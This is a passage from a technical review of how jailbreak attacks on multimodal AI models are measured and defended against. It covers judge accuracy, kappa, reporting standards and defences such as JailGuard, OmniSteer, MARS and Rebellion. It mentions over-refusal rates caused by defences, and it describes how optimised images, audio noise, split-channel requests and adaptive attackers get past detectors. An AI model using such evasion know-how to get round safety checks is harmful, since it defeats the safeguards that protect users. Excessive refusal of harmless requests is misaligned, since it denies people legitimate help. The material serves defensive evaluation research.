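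People judged only 1,437 of the answers, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper gives 78%, apparently because it swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The first judge was therefore wrong about nearly four in five of the answers it flagged in this collection.

The researchers next tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did only slightly better on average, and their accuracy depended on the model and the attack. For plain requests, one judge classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers correctly and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Changing the score at which a judge labels an answer harmful would not help much. For Llama's answers, one judge scored a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

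The near-chance result applies only to answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, because people labelled no others. The test therefore left out most of the plain refusals, which judges usually label correctly. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and a judge correctly labels all 900 plain refusals but only half of the 100 difficult answers, as expected by chance. Its overall accuracy is then 95%.

If 20 of those difficult answers are harmful, the judge will on average flag 10 of them, along with 40 of the 80 harmless ones. It then reports an ASR of 5% when the true rate is 2%. A judge with high overall accuracy can therefore report an ASR more than twice the true rate.

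Schwinn and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. In the example, precision is 20% and the corrected ASR is 1%, which is now too low because it leaves out the 10 harmful answers that the judge missed. Schwinn and colleagues can't tell how many harmful answers were missed in their own data, because people did not label the answers that the first judge left unflagged.

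Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from false alarms. In one of the researchers' comparisons, an attack that keeps trying randomly altered copies of a request had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. The random-text attack in the SABER tests uses the same approach, and only automatic judges scored it, so its ASR of 93% after 1,000 attempts may be too high.

Some of the judges' errors may be disagreements about what counts as harm. The people labelling answers looked at whether the model attempted to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work, while a judge may have learned a different definition. The study does not separate these disagreements from other errors.

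Using several judges does not solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Three of the four judges were each right only 17% to 30% of the time when the other judges were all wrong about an answer.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Studies often validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people or with another judge. That percentage can be misleadingly high when most answers have the same label. If two judges each label 90% of answers safe, independently and at random, they will agree about 82% of the time.

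Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that both interpret and generate images on Uni-SafeBench, an April 2026 benchmark with 2,939 malicious requests. Qwen3-VL 8B judged the answers, and a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family then labeled them again. The smaller judge labeled 23.3% of the answers unsafe and the larger one 31.2%, and the two agreed on 87.7%.

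By chance, both would say "unsafe" for 0.233 × 0.312 = 7.3% of answers and "safe" for 0.767 × 0.688 = 52.8%, a total of about 60%. So

κ = (0.877 − 0.600) / (1 − 0.600) ≈ 0.69

which matches the published 0.693.

Kappa doesn't show whether the disagreements cancel out, and here they mostly didn't. The rates imply that about 10% of all answers were flagged only by the larger judge and about 2% only by the smaller one. Switching to the larger judge therefore raised the unsafe rate by 8 points for the same answers. The judges differed most on requests in which both the text and the image were harmful, where the rate rose from 31.4% to 42.0%. For text requests to generate malicious text, it rose by only half a point.

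The 87.7% is agreement between two automatic judges. Peng and colleagues also compared the smaller judge with three human experts, who agreed with it on 94.4% of a sample, but they did not test the larger judge this way. If both percentages held for the same answers, the larger judge would disagree with people at least 6.7% of the time (12.3 − 5.6), slightly more than the smaller judge's 5.6%.

In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) compared their judge with human raters on 200 answers to requests combining text and images. The judge, GPT-5.4, received a written description of the relevant evidence but not the image. The table shows its agreement with the human raters alongside the figures for the other judges. The second-to-last row comes from Larsen, who had Llama 3.1 70B label some of the answers that Claude 3.5 Haiku also labeled.

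| Comparison | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, two automatic judges | 87.7% | 60% | 0.69 |
| Larsen, two automatic judges | 89.1% | 71% | 0.62 |
| Li and Liu, judge against people | 92.5% | 32% | 0.89 |

Larsen's two judges agreed more often than those of Peng and colleagues but had a lower kappa, because most of the answers were refusals, which were easy to agree on. They agreed much less often about which answers fully complied, and those answers matter most. At least one judge labelled 3,453 answers as full compliance, and both judges gave that label to only 1,417 of them (41%).

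The high kappa in *EviSafe* is encouraging, but it comes from one sample of 200. It also measures agreement on four kinds of response, from a plain answer to a refusal, so it isn't directly comparable with a kappa for "safe" and "unsafe" labels.

### What counts as safe

Even a perfect judge needs a rule for answers that are neither clear refusals nor full compliance. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and gives 50 refusals, 15 irrelevant answers because it misunderstood, 15 partly helpful answers and 20 fully harmful ones. Its ASR depends on the rule:

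| What counts as a successful attack | ASR |
|---|---|
| Any answer that is not a refusal | 50% |
| Partial or full help | 35% |
| Full help only | 20% |
| Full help, leaving out misunderstood requests | 24% |

A model's attack success rate (ASR) depends on whether partial answers count as unsafe. In Larsen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 5.9% of its answers and helped in part in another 10.9%, so its ASR could be 6% or 17%. The rule also affects how stable a model looks. Averaged across the four models, 24.9% of requests flipped with three labels, 17.8% when partial answers counted as unsafe, and 11.4% when they counted as safe. MUSE, the platform that tested several channels, reports both a strict and a lenient ASR instead of choosing one rule.

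*Seeing the Threat*, by Ren, Dras and Naseem, proposes labelling answers in two stages. The first separates failures to follow the instruction, refusals and successful attacks, so a misunderstanding isn't counted as a refusal. The second measures how far an answer fulfils the harmful request and divides refusals into direct, soft and partial ones, the last of which still help. A judge that looks for an apology would count these partial refusals as safe, as happened with SALMONN 13B in the emotion study.

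The scheme makes it easier to see why a model scored well, but people or automatic judges still have to decide which category each response belongs in. An irrelevant answer may be a misunderstanding or a deliberate evasion, and the text alone may not show which.

Uni-SafeBench counts refusals separately from other harmless answers, which shows that models with similar rates of unsafe answers can refuse at very different rates. When answers were judged together with the request, 5.8% of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's were unsafe, compared with 4.5% of GPT-4o's. But Qwen2.5-VL explicitly refused 15% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 59% of the time. Most of Qwen2.5-VL's answers were harmless but weren't refusals, a group that can include useful warnings as well as irrelevant replies.

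A model may also respond correctly by luck. Li and Liu asked 11 models to respond to a request normally and, separately, to identify what made it safe or dangerous. In 29.8% of 12,459 cases, the normal response was right but the model's account of the evidence was incomplete or wrong. Both were right in 9.8%. A model that gives a poor account may still have used the right evidence, so 29.8% is an upper estimate of how often models were right by luck. Still, a correct response paired with a poor account gives less reason to expect the model to respond correctly when the image changes.

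Results also depend on how a study handles missing answers. Zhang and colleagues counted empty responses as refusals, while Li and Liu excluded any request that lacked a required answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that removed 149 of 1,181 requests. The model responded correctly to 44% of the rest. That figure would have been 38% if the excluded requests had all been counted as wrong, and 51% if they had all been counted as right.

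### The minimum a study should report

A study should report how many answers it collected for each request and the temperatures of the model and the judge. Monteuuis and colleagues consider the model's temperature less important because it did not change the ranking of the attacks. But it should still be reported, because the flip rates Larsen measured more than doubled between temperatures 0 and 1 on three of the four models.

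How many repeats a study needs depends on what it measures. Three answers per request may settle the majority label, but if a request has a 5% chance of success, three answers would include no successes 86% of the time. With 20 answers, that falls to 36%, and it takes 59 to bring it down to 5%. For estimating the average ASR, extra requests are more useful than extra repeats. If the chances of success follow the Beta distribution in the example above, the standard error is 1.6 points with ten answers to each of 100 requests, but 0.7 points with one answer to each of 1,000 requests.

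Every rate needs a confidence interval, even a rate of zero. If none of 100 harmful requests succeeds, the true rate could still be about 3%. Repeated answers to one request are not independent, so the interval should come from resampling whole requests, as Han and colleagues did with their five voices.

A study that compares two conditions should report how many requests flip in each direction. It should also report how many flip when the same condition runs twice, to show how much variation is ordinary.

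People should check the judge's labels on a random sample of answers from each condition, including answers it labeled safe. The study can then report how many flagged answers were harmless and how many harmful ones the judge missed. A single agreement figure for the whole study isn't enough, because a judge that makes more mistakes on one condition than another can make the two look different when they aren't. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes its labels more repeatable but not more accurate.

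Finally, researchers should report the worst condition alongside the average. MiniCPM-o gave harmful answers to 4.9% of spoken requests on average across six emotions, but to 16.9% when the voice was very angry. Because of chance, the worst of many conditions will look somewhat worse than it really is, so researchers should also say how many they tried. They could also use half of the requests to find the worst condition and the other half to measure it.

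## What the findings mean for the design of defences

Inconsistent answers are a weakness, but defenders can also use them to detect attacks. If an adversarial image works only in the exact form the attacker gave it, a small alteration should break the attack and change the model's answer, while the same alteration to an ordinary photograph should leave the answer unchanged. Some defences check for this difference. Others try to make the model reach the same decision about a request whether it arrives as text, an image or audio.

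### Divergent answers as an alarm

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023, revised for journal publication in 2025) built *JailGuard*, a detector based on the first idea. It makes eight altered copies of each input. For an image, it picks one of three alterations at random for each copy: rotation, blurring or a reduction in the number of colours. The model answers all eight copies, and JailGuard measures how much the answers differ.

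To do this, it turns each answer into a vector, the average of the vectors for its words, and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of answers. Each answer then has a row of eight similarities (including one with itself), which JailGuard divides by their sum so that they add up to 1. If Qᵢ and Qⱼ are the rows for answers i and j, the divergence between them is

D(i, j) = Σ Qᵢ(k) × log( Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k) )

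summed over the eight answers k. The divergence is 0 when the rows are identical. JailGuard flags the input as an attack if any pair of answers reaches a threshold, which is 0.025 for images. It also flags any input whose eight answers all contain a refusal phrase, because eight similar refusals would otherwise look like agreement on a harmless request.

One deviating answer in eight can trigger the alarm if it differs enough from the rest. Suppose seven answers are identical and the eighth is a refusal, with a similarity of 0.5 to the others. The row for an ordinary answer has seven entries of 0.133 and one of 0.067, and the row for the refusal has seven of 0.111 and one of 0.222. The larger of the two divergences is about 0.13, five times the threshold. If the refusal's similarity to the others were 0.8, the divergence would be 0.012 and the input would pass.

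The image test used MiniGPT-4, with 400 attacks that had already worked on the model and 600 harmless inputs. Half of the attacks were optimised images and half were pictures with written words in them. JailGuard caught 88% of the attacks and classified 83% of all inputs correctly. The better of the two existing detectors in the comparison caught 34% of the attacks.

JailGuard's false alarms are a bigger problem than its accuracy suggests. The published rates imply that it flagged 124 of the 600 harmless inputs, or 21%. If 100 of every 10,000 inputs were attacks, it would catch 88 of them and flag about 2,050 harmless inputs, so 96% of its alarms would be false. It could also perform worse on new inputs, because the researchers chose the alterations and the threshold using 70% of the data and then reported results on all of it.

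Using more copies does not solve this. In a smaller test with 200 inputs, the share of attacks caught rose from 60% with two copies to 100% with 32, but accuracy usually peaked between 6 and 14 copies. Each extra copy also gives a harmless input another chance to produce an odd answer. Some requests, such as asking for group chat names, get different answers every time even when nobody has altered them.

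Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tested JailGuard against attackers who know part of its method, but only with text. Two of its text alterations concentrate on the sentences with the most frequent words, so the researchers added innocent sentences full of such words to 200 attack prompts. Detection fell from 90% to 84% for one of these alterations and by 1.5 percentage points for the other. This test provides little evidence about images, where the alterations don't depend on word counts. It also didn't include attacks designed to keep working after the alterations, which would be the more obvious countermeasure.

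### Consistent answers that are not safe

Later results for JailGuard are less favourable. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, from December 2025, retested it on two newer models, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs. The table compares JailGuard with one of the detectors the study proposes, at the layer where that detector was most accurate on each model. All figures are percentages.

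| Model | Detector | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | JailGuard | 76 | 86 | 35 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | Nearest examples | 92 | 94 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | JailGuard | 56 | 64 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Nearest examples | 89 | 96 | 18 |

JailGuard was barely better than guessing on Qwen2.5-VL, and the study found three causes. Qwen refused some attacks in nearly every altered form, so its answers diverged little. Other attacks succeeded in many altered forms, so the answers again agreed. Rotating photographs changed the correct answers to some harmless questions about them, which set off false alarms.

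The first cause is partly due to scoring. The original test contained only attacks that had worked on the model, while the retest counts an input as harmful whether or not the attack succeeds. JailGuard is therefore penalised for missing attacks that Qwen refused anyway. The second cause is a real failure. Divergence can only reveal an attack that sometimes fails, so the signal disappears as attacks become more reliable.

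The study's own detectors generate no extra answers. They take the model's activations at the last position of the input, just before it starts to answer, and compress them to 256 numbers. The version in the table then computes

score = distance to the 50th-nearest harmless example − distance to the 50th-nearest harmful example

and flags inputs with high scores. This adds about 4% to the time the model needs to process an input, whereas JailGuard needs eight full answers. But the method requires access to the model's activations, so only somebody who runs the model can use it.

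How well a detector works also depends on the examples it learns from. The detectors failed on attacks spread over several turns of conversation until they were given 5 to 10 examples of such attacks. Including harmful examples seems to matter. An earlier detector, JailDAM, learned only from harmless inputs and treated anything unfamiliar as suspect. When the test included new kinds of harmless input, such as questions about medical images, the share of JailDAM's alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 57%.

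### Voting over altered copies

A defence can combine divergent answers instead of raising an alarm. SmoothGuard adds noise to copies of the input and aggregates the model's answers to them. The simplest way to aggregate is a majority vote, and a short calculation shows when it helps.

Suppose a defence makes five copies, each copy independently has a chance p of getting a harmful answer, and every other answer is a refusal. The majority is harmful if at least three answers are, which has a probability of

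10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Under a stricter rule, the system refuses the request if the model refuses any of the five copies. A harmful answer then gets through only if all five answers are harmful, which has probability p⁵, where p is the probability of a harmful answer to a single copy. If the model refuses each copy of a harmless request with probability q, the system refuses that request with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁵.

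| Outcome | One copy | Majority of five | Refuse if any copy is refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer, every request at 30% | 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Harmful answer, every request at 60% | 60% | 68% | 8% |
| Harmful answer, half of requests at 60% and half at 0% | 30% | 34% | 4% |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 5% | 0.1% | 23% |

A majority vote amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. It reduces a 30% chance of a harmful answer to 16% but increases a 60% chance to 68%. The same applies to false refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 63% of borderline requests that came with a blank image. If each of those requests had a 63% chance of refusal, voting would raise the rate to 73%.

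An average can't predict what voting will do. The average chance is 30% in both the first and third rows, but in the third it comes from requests that the model answers more than half the time, so voting makes the result worse. Larsen's repeated runs suggest that real requests differ in this way.

Assuming independence is also optimistic, because five noisy copies of one image still show the same picture and come with the same text. If all five get the same answer, neither rule changes the outcome. An attacker can also try again. If the defence draws new noise each time, a 0.2% chance of success per attempt becomes a 22% chance of at least one success over 100 attempts.

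An experiment with JailGuard shows a similar trade-off, though only for text. The researchers kept the same altered copies but replaced the divergence test with the majority vote of SmoothLLM, an older defence that looks for refusal phrases. Detection fell from 86% of attacks to 42%, while false alarms fell from 14% of harmless prompts to 5%. Some of the missed attacks redirect the model to a different task instead of asking for something harmful, and a vote on refusal phrases can't detect them however many copies it uses.

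### One refusal direction for several channels

A different kind of defence is meant to make refusal equally strong in every channel. Wang, Li and colleagues found that the refusal signal in Qwen2.5-Omni weakens when a request is split between channels, and they used this finding to develop one such method, OmniSteer.

They start with the refusal vectors v₁ to vₘ, one for each kind of input, and look for the direction the vectors have in common. This is the unit vector u that makes

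(u · v₁)² + … + (u · vₘ)²

as large as possible. Adding a multiple of this shared vector to the model's activations pushes it towards refusal. They first tried multiples of fixed size on requests split between text and one other channel:

| Strength | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No push | 78.9 | 95.2 |
| 0.02 | 92.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.05 | 94.5 | 82.2 |
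| 0.1 | 99.8 | 46.2 |

Applying the shared vector at the smallest strength gave most of the benefit and raised false refusals by 1.5 points. At the largest strength, the model refused more than half of harmless requests. A vector taken from text alone did almost as well as the shared one at the smallest strength, with 91.9% of harmful requests refused and the same share of harmless ones answered.

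OmniSteer replaces the fixed steering strength with one that depends on the input. At each chosen layer, a small network sets the strength based on the activations. Training rewards the network for moving harmful inputs past a threshold in the refusal direction and for keeping harmless ones below another threshold, and it penalises high strength. The training data cover text, audio, text with images and text with video.

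Across three models and nine tests, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 69.9% to 91.2%. The average hides a failure, which shows up when each model's worst test stands next to its average (refusal rates in per cent):

| Model | Average, before | Average, with OmniSteer | Worst test, before | Worst test, with OmniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 68 | 97 | 48 | 85 |
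| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 80 | 94 | 55 | 82 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 61 | 82 | 25 | 41 |

MiniCPM-o did worst on the test that combined text, an image and audio. With text, video and audio, OmniSteer slightly lowered its refusal rate, from 58% to 55%. OmniSteer's training data contained no three-channel inputs, but the method still worked on them in the other two models. A defence that extends to new combinations of inputs on one model may therefore not do so on another. On MiniCPM-o's worst test, placing a simple instruction to be responsible before and after the request worked better than OmniSteer, with a refusal rate of 63%.

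The increase in false refusals also varies by channel. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of harmless requests answered fell by 8.5 points for text and 10 for audio, but did not fall for text with images. For audio, refusals of harmful requests rose by 15 points. By the break-even formula used earlier for blank images, that trade-off is worthwhile when 1% of requests are harmful only if a harmful answer is at least 66 times as bad as a false refusal.

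The study reports no results on harmless requests with video or three-channel inputs. This makes Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal rate of more than 99.9% on harmful three-channel requests hard to interpret, because the model might also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. It can't be refusing everything, since its accuracy on OmniBench, a general test of ability across channels, rose from 40% to 42%. But OmniBench uses ordinary questions, so it doesn't measure how the model treats harmless requests that sound dangerous.

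### Refusal directions taken from text alone

In June 2026, D'Incà and colleagues went further with Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), a method that uses no harmful images. It takes the refusal direction from typed requests and applies it to pictures and video.

A simple version of it caused too many refusals. At one layer of Gemma 3, pushing activations along the text-derived direction made the model refuse 96% of safe pictures. The activations for pictures already pointed towards refusal, whatever the pictures showed. To correct for this, the researchers averaged the model's activations for plain images in random colours and subtracted that average from the activations for every input. The coloured images serve the same purpose as the blank canvas in the earlier experiments.

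If h stands for the activations for an input, h₀ for the average over the coloured images and d for the unit vector that points towards refusal, the method amounts to

if (h − h₀) · d > 0, replace h with h + r × d

where r is the distance from h − h₀ to the nearer of two reference points, the average activations for accepted and for refused text requests. Inputs on the harmless side stay as they are. Everything on the other side gets a push of length r, even if it is only just over the line, so a borderline harmless request can receive a strong push.

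The table shows the results before and after, as percentages. The pictures come from a test in which the model captions safe and unsafe images. The videos are harmful and paired with innocent-sounding text. The last column is accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images.

| Model | Unsafe pictures refused | Safe pictures refused | Harmful videos refused | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
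| Gemma 3 4B | 18 → 43 | 0.1 → 1.3 | – | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 29 → 69 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11 → 70 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 5 → 12 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14 → 79 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 29 → 88 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23 → 51 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 26 → 78 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

The gains on pictures are large for a method that needs no training, but they don't carry over evenly to video. InternVL3.5 refuses 70% of unsafe pictures but only 12% of harmful video requests. A competing method, trained on multimodal safety data, made Gemma 3 refuse 90% of unsafe pictures but also 71% of safe ones.

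Qwen3.5 has the lowest rate of false refusals on safe pictures but the largest loss of ability, with its exam accuracy falling by a quarter. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal. A developer who counted false refusals only on the safe pictures would have missed the drop in accuracy.

The researchers also tested the defence without the correction based on the coloured images. Molmo2 then refused 99% of safe pictures instead of 7%, and InternVL3.5 refused 64% instead of 10%. Among the studies in this section, this is the clearest experimental evidence that a defence for images should account for the effect of including any image, regardless of its content.

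The scoring favours refusal over other safe responses. It counts captioning an unsafe picture with a suitable warning as a failure, although DUAL-Bench treats that response as ideal. The study did not test audio, and it measured false refusals on safe pictures but not on safe videos.

### Training audio models against small shifts

For audio, Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) tried in *Rebellion* to make refusal robust through training. They trained Qwen2-Audio 7B to reason before answering, using 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety and 2,000 ordinary ones.

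Ordinary training of this kind stopped the model from answering plain spoken requests from AdvBench but left it open to attacks that add optimised noise to the recording. The noise shifts the model's activations slightly, and the researchers suspected that this shift was enough to turn a refusal into an answer. Rebellion therefore trains the model under the most damaging shift of limited size. In symbols, it looks for the parameters w that minimise

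α × [ largest safety loss at w under any shift ε no longer than ρ ] + (1 − α) × ordinary loss at w

where ρ limits the size of the shift and α sets the weight of safety. Finding the exact worst shift at every step would take too long. The researchers approximate it with a single step of length ρ in the direction that increases the safety loss fastest.

With Rebellion, the share of harmful answers to reworded spoken requests fell from 51% under ordinary safety training to 0%. The results for added noise depend on how long the noise lasts:

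| Length of added noise | Harmful answers, ordinary safety training (%) | Harmful answers, Rebellion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 26 | 1 |
| 6 seconds | 85 | 9 |
| 9 seconds | 90 | 29 |
| 12 seconds | 90 | 33 |

Rebellion helps at every length of noise, but a test with only three seconds of noise would have made the problem look solved. All the percentages for this attack are multiples of 1.25, which suggests 80 recordings per condition. If so, the 1% represents a single recording, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

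Huang and colleagues' attack test is stricter than JailGuard's in one respect, because they optimised the noise afresh against each trained model. They designed the noise to make the model begin its answer with agreement. At 12 seconds, 65% of the answers began that way, but about half of those models' answers then went back to reasoning about safety and ended in a refusal. An attack that also tried to prevent this second round of reasoning might do better, but the study did not test one.

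Rebellion matched the accuracy of ordinary safety training on school maths problems and did slightly better on biology questions, but the study does not report how often the model refused harmless requests. A model that had learned to refuse anything that sounded unusual could produce the same results. The benefit also depends on ρ. When the researchers made it ten times larger, harmful answers with three seconds of noise rose back to 29%, and accuracy in biology fell from 46% to 39%.

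The tests covered one model and did not vary emotion, accent or speaker. A model that is robust to optimised noise might also be robust to an angry voice, since both shift its activations, but the two shifts may have little in common.

### Separate guardrails

A separate guardrail can stay in place when the protected model changes, though it makes mistakes of its own.

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) checks audio in two ways. One part of the system detects cues in the sound itself, such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice or a scream. The other transcribes the speech and checks the text. A final step combines the two results according to the setting, so a voice-cloning service can block celebrity voices while a voice chat mainly checks the words.

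This design suits both kinds of request in the emotion and voice studies. When anger should make no difference, a judge that receives only the transcript can't react to it, as long as the transcription is correct. When a child asks how to replace a ceiling light, the other path can pick up the child's voice, which the transcript leaves out. I infer this from the design, since Kang and colleagues didn't test it with those requests. Transcription errors could also bring the inconsistency back for strong accents or noisy recordings.

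Kang and colleagues report that their guardrail had about 15% better accuracy than Gemini 3 used as a guardrail, with nearly half the delay. Part of the advantage may come from how they built their benchmark of more than 10,000 recordings in 17 languages. They kept harmful recordings only if existing transcript-based filters had failed to flag them, so the benchmark leaves out many cases that a simpler guardrail would get right. It includes deliberately difficult harmless recordings, such as news reports and film sirens, so it also tests for false alarms.

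In October 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested guardrails across text, images, audio and video in *Omni-UBench*. They collected about 184,000 inputs from 37 sources and evaluated 15 systems, including dedicated guardrails and general models asked to act as guardrails. Large general models did well without special training. The dedicated guardrails had trouble with elaborate attacks and with requests whose intent was hidden across channels.

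Two of the tests check whether guardrails base their decisions on the wrong evidence. In one, the researchers replaced an input with a blank image of the same size, a silent clip of the same duration, or a meaningless word repeated to the same length. A guardrail should pass these, but existing ones often called them unsafe. This test is fair only if any accompanying text is also harmless. In the other, the researchers paired phrases that are common in attacks, such as a request to list the steps of an activity shown in a picture, with ordinary pictures, recordings and videos. Guardrails again raised false alarms.

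These are the same weaknesses that researchers found in the models. This is unsurprising, since two of the guardrail families tested, OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni, are fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Omni. A guardrail built on the model it protects, or on a close relative, may fail on the same inputs.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 25% of split requests and a guardrail misses 20% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 5% get through. If the model answers every request that the guardrail misses, 20% get through. False refusals add up in either case. A guardrail that blocks 10% of harmless requests and a model that refuses 5% together reject about 14.5% if the two are independent. So a developer has to test the model and guardrail together, because their separate results don't determine the combined error rates.

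### Accepting a defence by its worst condition

If an attacker can choose the channel, a defence should be accepted on its worst result rather than its average, because the attacker can pick the channel where it is weakest. MiniCPM-o with OmniSteer refuses 82% of harmful requests on average but 41% in its worst test. This recommendation is an inference, since no study covered here has compared systems accepted on their worst result with systems accepted on their average.

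The rule works only with enough requests in each condition. Suppose a developer wants harmful answers to stay below 2% in each of 24 conditions, the number of versions in Omni-SafetyBench. If 149 requests in a condition produce no harmful answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate there is below 2%. The developer doesn't need to correct for the number of conditions, because a defence with a true rate of 2% or more in any condition has at most a 5% chance of passing that condition's test.

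Good defences would usually fail a test that allowed no harmful answers in any of the 24 conditions. A defence with a true harmful-answer rate of 0.1% in every condition would pass only about 3% of the time. If the test used 500 requests per condition and allowed up to four harmful answers in each, the same defence would pass more than 99% of the time, and a defence with a true rate of 2% in any condition would pass less than 5% of the time. That test would take 12,000 requests and a judge with an error rate well below 2%, which the judges tested so far may not have.

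The conditions should cover every channel the system accepts and every combination of them, with requests presented both whole and split between channels. The evidence for this is fairly direct. OmniSteer failed on one model when tested on a combination missing from its training data, and MARS gave InternVL3.5 a large gain on pictures but a small one on video. The conditions should also include a silent recording and several uninformative images, not just one white square. Results with both MARS and Omni-UBench support including the images, but only those with Omni-UBench support including the recording.

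Developers need to repeat the whole test for each new model release, even if the defence has not changed. MARS did not lower Qwen3-VL's exam accuracy, but it cut Qwen3.5's by a quarter. JailGuard was useful on one model but almost useless on another. Shared benchmarks that compare many defences, such as OmniSafeBench-MM, can help developers choose which to try, but a ranking on one set of models may not hold for the next release.

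Developers should also limit false refusals in each condition. OmniSteer, MARS and Rebellion each report a gain in at least one channel without counting false refusals there. The harmless test requests should include both ordinary and borderline ones, because ordinary requests alone would not have revealed the blank canvas's effect on Claude. Developers should count correct answers as well, since a model can avoid refusing by giving an irrelevant reply, as models often did after machine unlearning.

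A fixed set of attacks can overstate how well a defence works. JailGuard's test of informed attackers covered only text, and OmniSteer and MARS were tested on attacks that predated them. Rebellion is the only one of these defences whose designers optimised the attack against the defended model, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 33% as the noise grew longer. An acceptance test should therefore give an attacker who knows the defence a fixed number of attempts at each request and report ASR@k.
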